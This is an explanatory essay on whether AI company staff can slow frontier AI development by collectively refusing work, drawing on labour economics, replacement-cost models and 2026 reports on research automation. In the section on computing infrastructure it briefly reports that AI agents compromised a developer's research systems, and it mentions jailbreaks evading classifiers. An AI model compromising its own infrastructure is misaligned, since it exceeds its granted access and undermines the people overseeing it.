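# Refusal by specialist staff as a safety check on AI developers

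## What does it mean for specialists to withhold their expertise?

Early in 2018, nine software engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that keeps a customer's computing on separate physical machines. Google needed the feature to win sensitive military contracts. After hearing the engineers' objections, Google's top technical executive said the company would postpone it, according to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018).

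This was a case of collective refusal, a joint decision by staff not to do certain work, or any work, until some condition holds. It interests people concerned with AI safety because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, depend on a fairly small number of researchers and engineers. These staff also tend to see what a new model can do before outsiders do. If enough of them refused to work on a model they thought dangerous, the company might have to stop, or at least wait.

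Withholding expertise is a narrower idea, meaning a refusal whose force comes from knowledge the employer cannot quickly get from anyone else. The Google case is a rather poor example. Bloomberg noted that the air gap was not very difficult technically and that Google could easily have found other engineers to build it, so rare know-how was probably not why the nine got their postponement. Workers have market power when their skills are scarce and positional power when a stoppage at their point in production would halt much else, and a group can have either without the other.

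The effect of a refusal also depends on whether the employer can meet the condition. If staff will not help release a model until somebody has tested whether it helps people make biological weapons, the company can end the dispute by running the tests. But if they will not train stronger models until safety research has caught up, no manager can meet that condition by a given date. A researcher whose whole job is training stronger models would in effect be asking for a transfer or resigning. That leaves little to negotiate, though the refusal might still delay the company.

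### The forms it takes

Refusals run from mild to severe, roughly in this order:

1. Staff decline one task and do everything else their managers ask. The nine Google engineers did this.
2. Staff ask to move to other work. The company keeps their skills and loses them only on the project they left, which is a small loss if one person asks and a large one if the whole team does.
3. Staff stop all work for a time. In November 2018 some 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment, an action that Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, credits with helping to end forced arbitration for full-time workers, a rule that had kept their complaints out of court.
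4. Staff threaten to resign together. In 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance, several Google engineers confronted the company's technical chief over allegations that Google had assisted it, and threatened to leave. He voiced his support for them, a former executive who attended the meeting told Bloomberg.
5. Staff resign together. The employer loses them for good, and they lose their place inside the company.
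6. A whole field declines a line of research. Hiring replacements no longer helps, because the replacements refuse too.

Pure examples of the last form are hard to find. In April 2018, fifty signatories pledged to boycott all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean technical university, over concerns that one of its centres was working on autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon made clear that it would not work on such weapons, but the boycott involved only fifty people, not a whole field. Belfield describes a closer example from the United States around 2020, when AI researchers generally did not work on weapons that select and kill targets by themselves, although the government and the management of several organisations wanted that to change. Belfield calls the researchers "veto players", a political science term for people who must agree before the status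 quo can change.

Individual resignations differ from joint ones, even when there are many. In a small survey of British tech workers that Belfield cites, 16% of those in AI had left a company over products they felt might harm society, compared with 5% of tech workers in general. Those rates are high, but the workers left different firms at different times, and an employer can replace people who leave one at a time.

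The order above reflects how much work staff withdraw, which is a poor guide to what they achieve by withdrawing it. A one-day walkout by thousands of people delays a company's work by a day. A handful of people declining one task can delay it by months if nobody else can do the task, but hardly at all if they are easy to replace.

### Petitions, whistleblowing, leaks and sabotage

In all six forms staff withhold their labour, and they do it openly. That is enough to tell refusal from its neighbours.

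People who sign a petition are not withholding their expertise, and managers can listen to them and carry on. More than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for using AI to analyse drone footage, but the signatures alone did not interrupt the work. The Next Web describes a 2026 letter from Google staff about classified military work. One signer, the DeepMind research engineer Sofia Liguori, said the main response to workers' concerns had been to encourage them to trust the leadership to sign good contracts. A petition can come before a refusal, and the number of signatures gives organisers some idea of how many colleagues might join a refusal.

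Whistleblowers give information about wrongdoing to somebody who can act on it, such as a regulator, and may keep doing their jobs in the meantime. This brings in outside pressure, whereas refusal takes away something the employer needs. A person can do both in the same week.

Refusal is different from leaking and sabotage. A leaker gives confidential material to outsiders without permission, and at an AI company that material could include the model itself. Leaks can also make it harder for staff and managers to be open with each other. Diane Greene, then head of Google's cloud business, told employees that she had delayed correcting a misstatement about the size of the Maven contract because she expected the correction to leak.

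A saboteur pretends to do the work while damaging it. The difference between sabotage and refusal matters a great deal for safety. If a tester openly declines to run an evaluation, managers know it hasn't been done and can find another way to do it or dispute the refusal. Falsified results would mislead everyone who relies on them about a possibly dangerous system. Some cases are close to the line. Declining to write new documentation is refusal, but deleting existing documentation is sabotage. Secretly working slowly also seems closer to sabotage, since the employer doesn't know there is a demand to answer.

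### Between exit and voice

The usual vocabulary for this comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. *Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008) defines exit as withdrawal from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as the attempt to improve it through communication. A customer exits by changing shops and uses voice by complaining to the manager. For an employee, the plainest versions are quitting and speaking up.

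Refusal falls between voice and exit. Unlike a petitioner, an engineer who declines a task withdraws something the employer wants, but she stays in her job and is still asking for something. Refusals range from declining one task, which is close to voice, to resigning together, which is close to exit. Even a joint resignation can be hard to distinguish from voice. Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, remarked that the hippies left ordinary American society so spectacularly that their departure was closer to voice than the quiet departures of earlier emigrants. A team that resigns together and publishes its reasons is doing something similar.

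Hirschman also described cases in which exit backfired, among them the Nigerian railways and public schools. The people who cared most about quality left, but their leaving did not force any improvement, and the complaints of those who stayed carried less weight without them. Similarly, if an AI company's most worried researchers quit one at a time, the company could carry on with fewer employees inclined to object.

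Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, gave the opposite advice in a 2019 interview that Belfield quotes. He said the best thing AI researchers could do was "vote with their feet", because there were too few of them to meet demand. Both men could be right, depending on how long the employer needs to restore the work by hiring, reassignment or automation. A departure hurts the company if that takes a year, but if it takes a week, the departure mostly hurts the colleagues who shared the objection.

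### From research to product

What staff can refuse depends on what their work involves. A frontier developer takes a model through roughly six stages, though the stages overlap and teams often return to an earlier one.

Pretraining comes first. Engineers start with a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, and feed it an enormous quantity of text and other data. The network predicts each fragment of the data from the fragments before it, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the predictions. This takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. People choose the data, write the software that spreads the job across the chips, and repair the run when something breaks. Pretraining produces a file of numbers called the model weights, and anyone with that file and enough computers can run the model.

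In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, such as fixing a fault in a program. A grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Staff design the tasks and the graders. A badly designed grader rewards the wrong behaviour, so reinforcement learning takes judgement as well as computing power.

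Staff then test the model, although in practice they test throughout. They measure what it can do, including harmful things, and try to provoke it into misbehaving. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for these results. For example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI then requires safeguards before deployment. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

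Deployment means putting a trained model to use, whether by the public, by a customer such as an army, or inside the company. Public release is only one form of it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes a research phase, in which staff train and test a model inside sealed-off computer systems, from internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work, and from external deployment. A safety review comes before each move to the next stage. Employees may therefore be working with a model before any outsider has heard of it, and a specialist who waits for the public launch to object has already missed the internal deployment.

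After releasing a model, the company has to run it on data-centre machines to answer users' requests, and maintain it. The safeguards alone need regular attention. The policy page of Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, still includes a plan from October 2024 under which staff would update classifiers, smaller programs that screen requests and answers, as they discovered new harmful patterns. When somebody found a jailbreak, a trick for getting past the safeguards, staff would patch it and retrain the classifiers. Belfield lists this kind of continuing maintenance as one reason technology companies cannot easily wait out a dispute with their employees.

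### Who decides on a release

The people who do this work do not formally decide whether a model is released. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. Senior leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The arrangement has been roughly the same since December 2023, when OpenAI named its leadership as the decision-maker and gave the board the right to reverse decisions, ETV Bharat reported. OpenAI has said that company leaders also brief the board committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee therefore gets at least part of its information from the people it oversees.

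By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November the company still named the same two bodies, but in looser wording: the advisory group "may" review its determinations and the board committee "may" oversee them.

According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the safety policy that Anthropic rewrote in February 2026, the company gives its board a formal veto only in special cases. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, must approve a risk report when the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk. This is roughly the argument that the model adds little to the danger that competitors' models already pose. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic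 could require board approval for every model above a certain capability level, which implies that it had no such rule. A revision in April let the Trust request outside review of the risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers.

Under this policy, Anthropic employees with regular clearance can read the risk reports without redactions, and anyone on the staff can flag a possible violation anonymously. In March 2026 Anthropic announced more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something breaks the policy. These measures give employees voice, in Hirschman's sense. Employees can learn what the company thinks the risks are and can object, but the executives can still proceed.

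Staff at AI developers have no vote, just as in an ordinary company. The owners choose directors, the directors appoint executives, and the executives direct employees, who have agreed to do the work in return for pay. Directors are legally accountable for the company's decisions in a way that employees generally are not. Even specialists whose job is to advise on danger hold their positions at management's discretion. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

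Executives sometimes stop of their own accord. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and later held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company needed more time to meet its own safety standards. Refusal becomes important when executives want to go ahead and the people who would have to do the work do not. The first question is when specialists can halt or slow a developer by refusing together. The second is whether others can rely on them to refuse when they judge a deployment harmful. A team that could stop a launch might never try, because its members disagree about the danger or fear for their jobs. Even immediate refusal might not stop a launch if the company can replace the team within weeks.

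## What gives a group of specialists the power to stop an operation?

Rare skill is one source of this power, but people without it can also have plenty. In a 2023 book on labour strategy, the historian John Womack gives the example of an office tower, which soon becomes impossible to work in if its janitors stay at home. A review of the book, New Politics' *Labor Power and Strategy*, traces the idea to John Dunlop, an industrial relations scholar who worked for the US National War Labor Board during the Second World War and had seen how badly unofficial strikes could disrupt production. In 1949 Dunlop wrote that successful unions needed workers in a "strategic" position, and that this was not the same as skill.

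### Position and scarcity

In *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2000) treats skill and position as two forms of structural power, the power workers have simply because of their place in the economy. It can come from a tight labour market or from a strategic location in a key industry. He contrasts it with associational power, which workers get by forming organisations such as unions, parties and works councils.

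Silver (2003), in *Forces of Labor*, divides structural power into two kinds, which correspond to market power and positional power. Market power can come from scarce skills, low unemployment, or being able to live without a wage for a while. Positional power comes from working inside a tightly connected process. For example, a railway strike can stop a manufacturer whose factories rely on parts arriving just in time.

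One of these two kinds of power can grow while the other shrinks. Silver's example is the assembly line, which reduced industrial workers' market power because employers could hire people with little or no experience. But it also let a fairly small number of people stop a whole plant. In the 1937 strike against General Motors in Flint, Michigan, workers turned the strike in their favor by occupying a single engine plant, according to New Politics.

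The janitors have positional power but very little market power, so they can disrupt the building only until the owner finds replacements. A researcher with a rare specialism might be in the opposite situation. Her employer could need a year to replace her but hardly notice her absence this month, if her project is one of several speculative long-term ones. Specialists need some of both kinds of power to stop an operation, because their work has to matter soon and nobody else can be ready to do it.

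In *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike* (1983), the Italian sociologist Luca Perrone examined whether workers strike more often when a strike in their industry would disrupt others. He estimated this disruptive power from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others. New Politics reports that he was surprised to find that this power had some effect on wages but little on how often workers went on strike. Perhaps the threat of a strike was enough, in which case a count of refusals would miss much of the influence that well-placed staff have.

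Perrone thought it better to hold such power in reserve than to use it. Nowak's *Strikes and decent work* revises that view because later research found that strikes raise wages by about 13%. But both results concern pay, and an employer may find it easier to raise wages than to give up a product.

Workers with this kind of power cannot always use it. Katy Fox-Hodess, who studies dockworkers in Latin America, argues in Womack's book that they often cannot exploit their position in countries where unions in general are weak. She adds that the state is more likely to step in when an industry is more strategic. In 2002 President George W. Bush invoked the Taft-Hartley Act, a US labour law, against the West Coast dockworkers' union. If a government came to see an AI developer as essential to national security, it might also intervene against the developer's staff.

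A group's power to stop an operation also depends on the people around it. After the union won recognition at General Motors, workers in well-placed departments gained from sudden local strikes, but a strike in one department could mean layoffs in the next. The historian Nelson Lichtenstein says this could destroy solidarity. Workers with little structural power face a different problem. In *Deepening Our Understanding of Labor Action*, which draws on the union campaign at Starbucks, Kallas (2026) notes that their strikes may not force an immediate settlement.

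### How AI staff looked in 2020

Belfield applied this kind of analysis to the AI community in a February 2020 paper, nearly three years before ChatGPT's release. He used a definition of bargaining power from the labour scholars Dau-Schmidt and Ellis, under which a side has power when it can impose costs on the other for failing to agree and can avoid or absorb its own. He also took five factors from them.

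The first factor is what the organisation sells. Large technology companies mostly served consumers, which made them sensitive to public opinion. Belfield thought Google was more exposed to it than Palantir, a data-analysis company that relies on large clients.

Belfield thought only one factor, the structure of bargaining, favoured employers. Few technology workers belonged to a union, and many had signed non-disclosure agreements, which limited what they could say in public even after leaving. But they earned enough to get by for a time without work, and could find similar jobs elsewhere.

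The third factor is how the organisation produces things. AI companies depended on highly skilled people and could not keep running with minimal staff. Belfield expected this to last, but thought it might weaken if companies moved from research towards applying known methods, because they could then manage with less skilled staff.

The fourth factor is general economic conditions, on which the data were poor. Estimates of the world's AI talent ranged from about 22,400 to 300,000 people. High salaries suggested that demand exceeded supply, but universities were training more students, and Belfield did not know whether demand or supply would grow faster.

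The fifth is commitment to collective action. He judged it fairly high, citing several prominent resignations, but wondered whether a larger community would hold together as well if its members had not all spent years at the same small conferences.

So four of the five factors favoured staff. That count may not hold today, since Belfield named the balance of talent and the cohesion of the community as open questions. His analysis also covers academics and campaigners as well as employees, and the staff of one company might be much easier or harder to replace than the field as a whole.

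Belfield also described how experts can influence decisions without stopping work. Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their subject works and what policy should follow. Nuclear scientists and strategists formed one before the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Such experts are more persuasive when the issue is uncertain, when they reach decision-makers early, and when they are more united than their opponents. At a company, they may convince executives that going ahead has more drawbacks than it seems, and those executives may then need little pressure to stop.

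His account of researchers as veto players implies a limit on their power, because a veto only protects the status quo. Once a model is running and earning money, the status quo favors the company. Refusing to start the work takes effect at once, but staff who refuse to maintain a running model have to wait for something to go wrong.

### When it pays an employer to give in

A simple condition helps to put these pieces together. It is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. Suppose an employer facing a refusal can either give in or wait until it has restored the work some other way. It does better to give in if

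weekly loss × replacement time > cost of yielding.

Suppose a developer has 40 people who know how to keep its main system running. Thirty of them refuse, and the other ten can't manage alone. Each week without the work costs the company $50 million, and replacing the thirty takes 12 weeks, so waiting them out costs $600 million.

If the thirty specialists want the company to drop a contract worth $200 million, it should drop the contract. If they want a pause that would cost $5 billion, it should wait until it can replace them. The same people with the same skills win the first dispute and lose the second because the pause would cost the company more than their absence. If their refusal costs the company $50 million a week, they would have to be irreplaceable for more than four weeks to win the contract dispute and more than 100 weeks to win the pause.

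Staff therefore have the most leverage when their demands require the company to give up little. They could plausibly get an extra round of testing or delay a launch by a few weeks, but would find it much harder to make the company abandon its main product. Refusal may therefore be less effective at stopping the most dangerous projects, because those may well be the most valuable ones too.

The pressure on the company also falls as it replaces the staff. After eight weeks it has lost $400 million that it can't get back. The remaining four weeks would cost it another $200 million, which is what the contract is worth, so from then on it has no financial reason to drop the contract. If the staff have not won by the eighth week, they probably won't.

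All this assumes that the specialists can hold out. If managers expect the thirty to return after three weeks, they expect to lose $150 million, and even the demand about the contract fails. Savings and outside job offers make it believable that the loss will continue, though they don't increase the weekly amount.

The other quantities are also uncertain. The figure of $50 million a week may be too high if a delayed product still earns most of its revenue later, or too low if a competitor takes the customers in the meantime. Managers may also expect yielding to cost more than the contract itself, because they fear a second demand next month.

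Researchers may also make demands that no employer can meet, such as the demand that safety research catch up before anyone trains stronger models. One objection is that researchers who refuse on those terms are leaving together and should not call it a strike. That seems right as far as bargaining goes, since no offer would bring them back. But the company still loses the time it takes to replace them. In the example, the researchers would gain 12 weeks of delay however much the work was worth, and nothing more unless their replacements also refused.

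### Bargaining together or separately

In a dispute over money, whether specialists do better as a group depends on how much they need one another. The Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing what several parties produce together, shows why. Under this rule, each party receives the amount it adds to the total when it joins the project, averaged over every order in which the parties could join one at a time.

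Suppose a company and three engineers can produce a surplus of 1, and the company needs only one of the engineers to do the job. They join the project in random order, and whoever makes it possible to proceed gets credit for the whole surplus. That is the company unless it joins first, in which case it is the first engineer to follow. The company is equally likely to join in any of the four positions, so its average share is 3/4 and the engineers split the other 1/4, or 1/12 each. If the engineers bargain as a bloc, there are only two parties and each needs the other, so the engineers' combined share doubles to 1/2.

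Now suppose the job needs all three engineers. Whoever arrives last completes the project, and each of the four parties is last a quarter of the time, so the engineers get 1/4 each, or 3/4 in total. As a bloc they would again get 1/2, which is a third less. Separately, each engineer can hold up the whole project, so there are three such threats, but a bloc can make only one.

The same reasoning covers the cases in between. If a project needs *k* of its *n* engineers, the engineers get *k*/(*n* + 1) of the surplus in total by bargaining separately and 1/2 as a bloc. If the developer with 40 key staff could keep its system going with any 11 of them, bargaining together would raise the staff's share from 11/41, about 27%, to 50%.

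Two pairs of economists reached these results by modelling the bargaining. In 1988, Henrik Horn and Asher Wolinsky showed that workers who can replace one another gain from a joint union, while workers who complement one another may do better bargaining separately. In 1996, Lars Stole and Jeffrey Zwiebel showed that a firm that negotiates with its employees one by one, without binding contracts, can end up with the Shapley division.

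But this theory is about how to divide a surplus, and it assumes that everybody wants the project to go ahead. Staff who think a deployment is harmful want no surplus at all, so their power depends on how many of them must refuse to stop it. If a job needs all three engineers, any one of them can stop it, but if any one of them can do the job, all three have to refuse. At the developer with 40 key staff, 30 have to refuse, because 29 refusals would leave 11 people, just enough to carry on.

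An indispensable specialist can stop an operation alone, whereas interchangeable specialists need to refuse together. Joining a bloc could even weaken an indispensable specialist's power. If three indispensable engineers agree to act by majority vote, one who objects has given up the veto she had on her own.

### How hard people are to replace

All of these examples depend on how quickly an employer can replace someone, which is hard to measure. People often quit when a company is already in trouble, so their departure may explain little of what happens afterward.

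Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, avoided this problem by studying deaths. In German social security records, they found about 34,000 full-time workers who died before the age of 65 at firms with 3 to 30 full-time staff. They excluded anyone with a hospital stay or a long sickness absence in the previous five years, so that most of the deaths would have been unexpected. They matched each firm with a similar one where nobody died that year and compared what happened next.

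After a worker died, the remaining workers' pay rose by about 0.6% in the following year, or €187 each, and they became slightly more likely to stay. Over five years their combined extra pay was about €4,241, or 13% of what the average deceased worker earned in a year. If firms could replace people instantly and without cost, a death would not affect the remaining workers' pay. Firms seem to have paid more to keep these workers because outsiders were a poor substitute.

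Firms were also slow to hire after a death. At the first yearly count, they were still short by an average of a third of a worker, and at the second by about an eighth. By the third, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

Jäger and colleagues used these responses and an economic model to estimate what it costs a firm to replace one worker. Their estimates range from 65% to 278% of a year's salary. The 65% figure allows for the possibility that some of the extra pay was for longer hours. Surveys of firms usually put hiring and training costs at around one month's pay. The estimated replacement costs were about twice as high where relatively few people nearby did the same job. This is consistent with market power, although the pay differences behind it were not statistically significant.

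The evidence is weaker for the people most relevant here. When a highly educated worker died, colleagues' pay fell by €84 on average, with a standard error of €182, so the true effect could easily be a rise. Managers' deaths seem to have lowered the pay of colleagues in other occupations, possibly because those colleagues depended on the manager and were worth less to the firm afterwards, much as two of the three indispensable engineers are useless without the third. But there were few such deaths, and the estimates are rough.

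One death at a small German firm is also very different from thirty people refusing on the same day. In the model, doubling the rate of hiring raises the cost of the next hire by only about 4%. That probably understates the trouble a company would have after losing most of a team, since the people who would normally train the newcomers would be gone too.

Even at the highest estimate, the cost of hiring replacements seems to be a secondary worry for a rich company. If each of the thirty refusers earned $1 million a year and cost 2.78 times that to replace, the total would be about $83 million, compared with $600 million for 12 weeks of lost work. The company would gladly pay the $83 million if that could prevent the delay.

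Software engineers informally measure this risk by the "bus factor" or "truck factor", the number of people who would have to disappear before a project stalled. Researchers can estimate it from the record of who wrote which parts of the code. A low number means that knowledge is concentrated, so a small group could stop the project. It doesn't measure how long the stoppage would last, because a capable colleague might take anywhere from a week to a year to learn the missing parts.

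### What a successful refusal should look like

If this account is roughly right, refusals that stop or delay something should mostly meet these conditions:

1. The work matters soon. Its absence costs the employer money, or blocks a launch, within days or weeks.
2. Enough people refuse that those who remain can't do the work. This might take one person or nearly everybody.
3. Replacement is slow, whether the employer tries new hires, transfers from other teams, contractors or software.
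4. Somebody at the company has the authority to grant the demand, and granting it costs less than waiting.
5. The staff can hold out for long enough, and managers believe that they will.
6. No outsider undoes the refusal. A government may order people back to work, or a customer may take the contract to another company whose staff are willing.

When a refusal succeeds without the second or third condition, as the one over Google's air gap seems to have done, the cause is probably something other than withheld expertise, such as bad publicity or managers who already had doubts.

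## Which work at an AI developer would stop, and is automation ending that power?

AI developers publish little about how many people each part of their work needs, but outsiders have a fair idea of what the work is. _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, divides it into more than sixty tasks, from deciding what to work on to keeping a released model available. Evidence about which of these tasks would delay a company if staff refused them, and how soon, has to come from accidents, pauses and what companies report about their own bottlenecks.

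### Training the next model

A large training run can continue across thousands of chips without its engineers until something breaks and somebody has to notice and repair it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe this monitoring as particularly tricky, because researchers rely on rules of thumb and have to improvise. They add that data on how well AI systems can help remain limited, so an unattended run might last an hour or several weeks. Engineers save copies of the model as it trains, so the company could resume from the last good copy once it had found replacements. Staff who refuse in the middle of a run would therefore probably do little more than delay it.

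Specialist staff might do better to refuse before a training run starts. A mistake in choosing the data or the design can waste months of computing, so a careful company would hesitate to hand those choices to newcomers.

Reinforcement learning depends on the people who design the tasks and the graders. If they all stopped working, the company could keep training on its existing tasks, but would gain less and less as the model mastered them. The loss might take weeks or months to matter, and nobody outside the companies seems to know how long.

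The company can also move its chips to a model that staff are still willing to work on. OpenAI made a similar shift in August 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities led managers to confine work on it to higher-security computer systems. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power going to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. But the amount going to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. Those figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

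So researchers who refuse to work on one model may hardly slow the company's overall research. To do that, they would have to refuse the alternative work too, which is much more to ask of people who object to only one model. The August figures cover a single week, though, and the researchers had no reason to resist the move. Researchers who thought their employer reckless might be less willing to help find other uses for the chips.

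### The computing infrastructure

Almost everyone at a developer relies on a few shared systems. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, after discovering that agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) had compromised its research infrastructure. Containers are sealed-off software environments in which agents can run programs. OpenAI soon restored the service with new restrictions, but reports that reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work.

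The engineers who run such a service have a lot of positional power. If it fails and they refuse to fix it, within hours other teams may be unable to work. These engineers have less market power than they used to, because AI agents have become good at this sort of repair. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting. People would normally have needed two or three days. At OpenAI, several teams that held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments have seen attendance fall this year, and one team has stopped holding them.

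Both companies chose these examples themselves, and they would be less likely to publicise a repair that went wrong. But if the examples are typical, infrastructure engineers are becoming easier to replace with software, which puts them in a position more like that of the janitors in Womack's office tower.

### Safety testing and release

A company can release an untested model unless someone with authority insists on waiting. Good testing takes people who can provoke dangerous behaviour and recognise it. If these people refuse to work, they delay the launch only if executives insist on testing, and only until the company finds other testers. Otherwise, the company releases the model with one safeguard fewer.

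If safety staff such as testers refuse to work, the next model may be less safe, leaving the public worse off than if they had kept working. Refusal by the people who make models more capable doesn't carry the same risk, because it delays the next model.

If releasing a model required the approval of the company's head of testing, she could stop the launch by withholding it. But managers might be able to replace her with someone more agreeable or change the rule. At OpenAI, as described earlier, leaders can approve or reject the safety group's advice, so if testers refuse to work, leaders lose evidence but can still make the decision.

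Outsiders might also do the testing. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access to internal systems and data comparable to what employees have. In a dispute, those evaluators could confirm the staff's concerns, but they could also run the tests that the staff had declined to run, which would make the refusal easier to ignore.

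Some safety work is harder for a company to do without, such as training models to follow instructions, because customers don't want a model that ignores them. But safety research as a whole took only about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in a sample week in July 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, although Anthropic counted work as capability research if it helped safety and capability equally. If every safety researcher stopped, most of the company's chips would still be in use.

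Releasing the model takes engineers to put it on the servers and people to handle prices, contracts and publicity. Few of them have rare skills, and managers could probably find substitutes within days. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay from around the start of 2025, makes a strong case for the power of AI staff, but a venture capitalist concedes in it that there may be no employee who could stop a release alone.

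### Serving and maintaining a finished model

Once the weights exist, the company can run the model without the people who made them. It needs engineers who keep the service fast and available and restore it after a failure, a job that Epoch AI lists separately from training. These engineers matter a great deal during an outage, because income stops at once. But their skills are fairly close to those of engineers at other large internet companies, and agents can now do part of the work. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors in the company's service by a factor of a thousand. Anthropic reports that the engineer overseeing the work estimated it would have taken a person four years.

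If its maintainers stopped work, a service might run for days or weeks before something serious broke. Its safeguards could weaken sooner, because people keep finding new jailbreaks. If nobody updates the classifiers that screen requests, the model becomes easier to misuse even while it still works for customers, so staff who refuse to maintain a model they think is dangerous could temporarily make it more dangerous.

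Refusal is therefore better suited to slowing the development of the next model than to getting the current one withdrawn. Some Google DeepMind employees in Britain seem to have reached a similar conclusion. Lovely, citing the Guardian, reports in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that in May 2026 they were considering "research strikes", in which they would avoid work likely to significantly improve products such as Gemini but keep making minor updates. They meant to do this unnoticed, which puts it near the line between refusal and secretly working slowly.

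A company that keeps selling its present model can also hold out longer. Suppose the next model is due in 20 weeks and would bring in an extra $50 million a week. If a refusal delays it by 12 weeks, the company loses $600 million, but none of it before week 20. Until then, managers may hope to make up the time. They will worry sooner if a competitor is about to release something better, since their customers could leave.

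### How many people can do frontier work

The smallest estimate comes from the Brookings essay, whose author once heard from an accomplished AI technologist that maybe 100 people in the world knew how to make a leading model. This is a secondhand guess, and the author adds that the number had since grown. Belfield's far larger figures counted AI talent in general. Both estimates could be roughly right, because someone who can improve an existing model may not know how to train the largest ones from scratch.

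A figure of 100 would also be of little help in estimating how many people must refuse at one company. If a company employs fifteen of them and needs only four, it can continue even if eleven refuse. And some of the 100 may be executives.

Pay is better evidence that companies find these people scarce. Brookings put packages for standout researchers at $5 million or more a year. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for talent later in 2025 pushed packages for the most elite into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and Lovely writes of billion-dollar packages. These are the extremes, and the totals usually include shares received over several years. A company may also pay partly to keep someone away from a competitor. Even so, it would hardly offer such sums if an ordinary engineer could do the same work.

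Others think that computing power matters more than people. A commenter on *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a conditional pledge among researchers, suggested that capabilities might depend more on resources than on researchers. The proposal's author replied that the labs still needed their researchers and a walkout would slow them, but agreed that this might not stay true for long. Anthropic likewise says that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a company can run and how fast. Anthropic sells tools for research, so it has an interest in this view, but its reasoning is plausible. Ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and in between most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

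However, expensive chips don't necessarily weaken researchers' bargaining position. If a training run costs $1 billion and one researcher's choices make it 10% more effective, she is worth about $100 million to the company, which would help explain the high pay. Idle chips also account for much of the cost of a refusal. The argument that staff are weak depends on a further assumption, that a company with enough chips can get nearly the same result from less talented people. The salaries suggest that companies did not believe this in 2025.

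### How much of the work AI does now

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published measures of how much of their own research AI carries out. The simplest is the share of code AI writes. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into Anthropic's production codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because some of the remaining lines are in automatically generated files, which people didn't write either. But lines of code are a poor measure of work. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

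A second measure uses Epoch AI's scale of automation, which runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the work with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Reuters reports that in August Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from about 1% in March, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. None of it was fully autonomous. Epoch AI calls its scale quite subjective, so a change of one level may partly reflect which person or AI did the rating.

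OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. An hour of agent time may achieve much more or much less than an hour of human work, so this doesn't mean that agents do three quarters of the research. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents at list prices, equivalent to about $150,000 over a working year.

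OpenAI also reports that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still chose research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a model.

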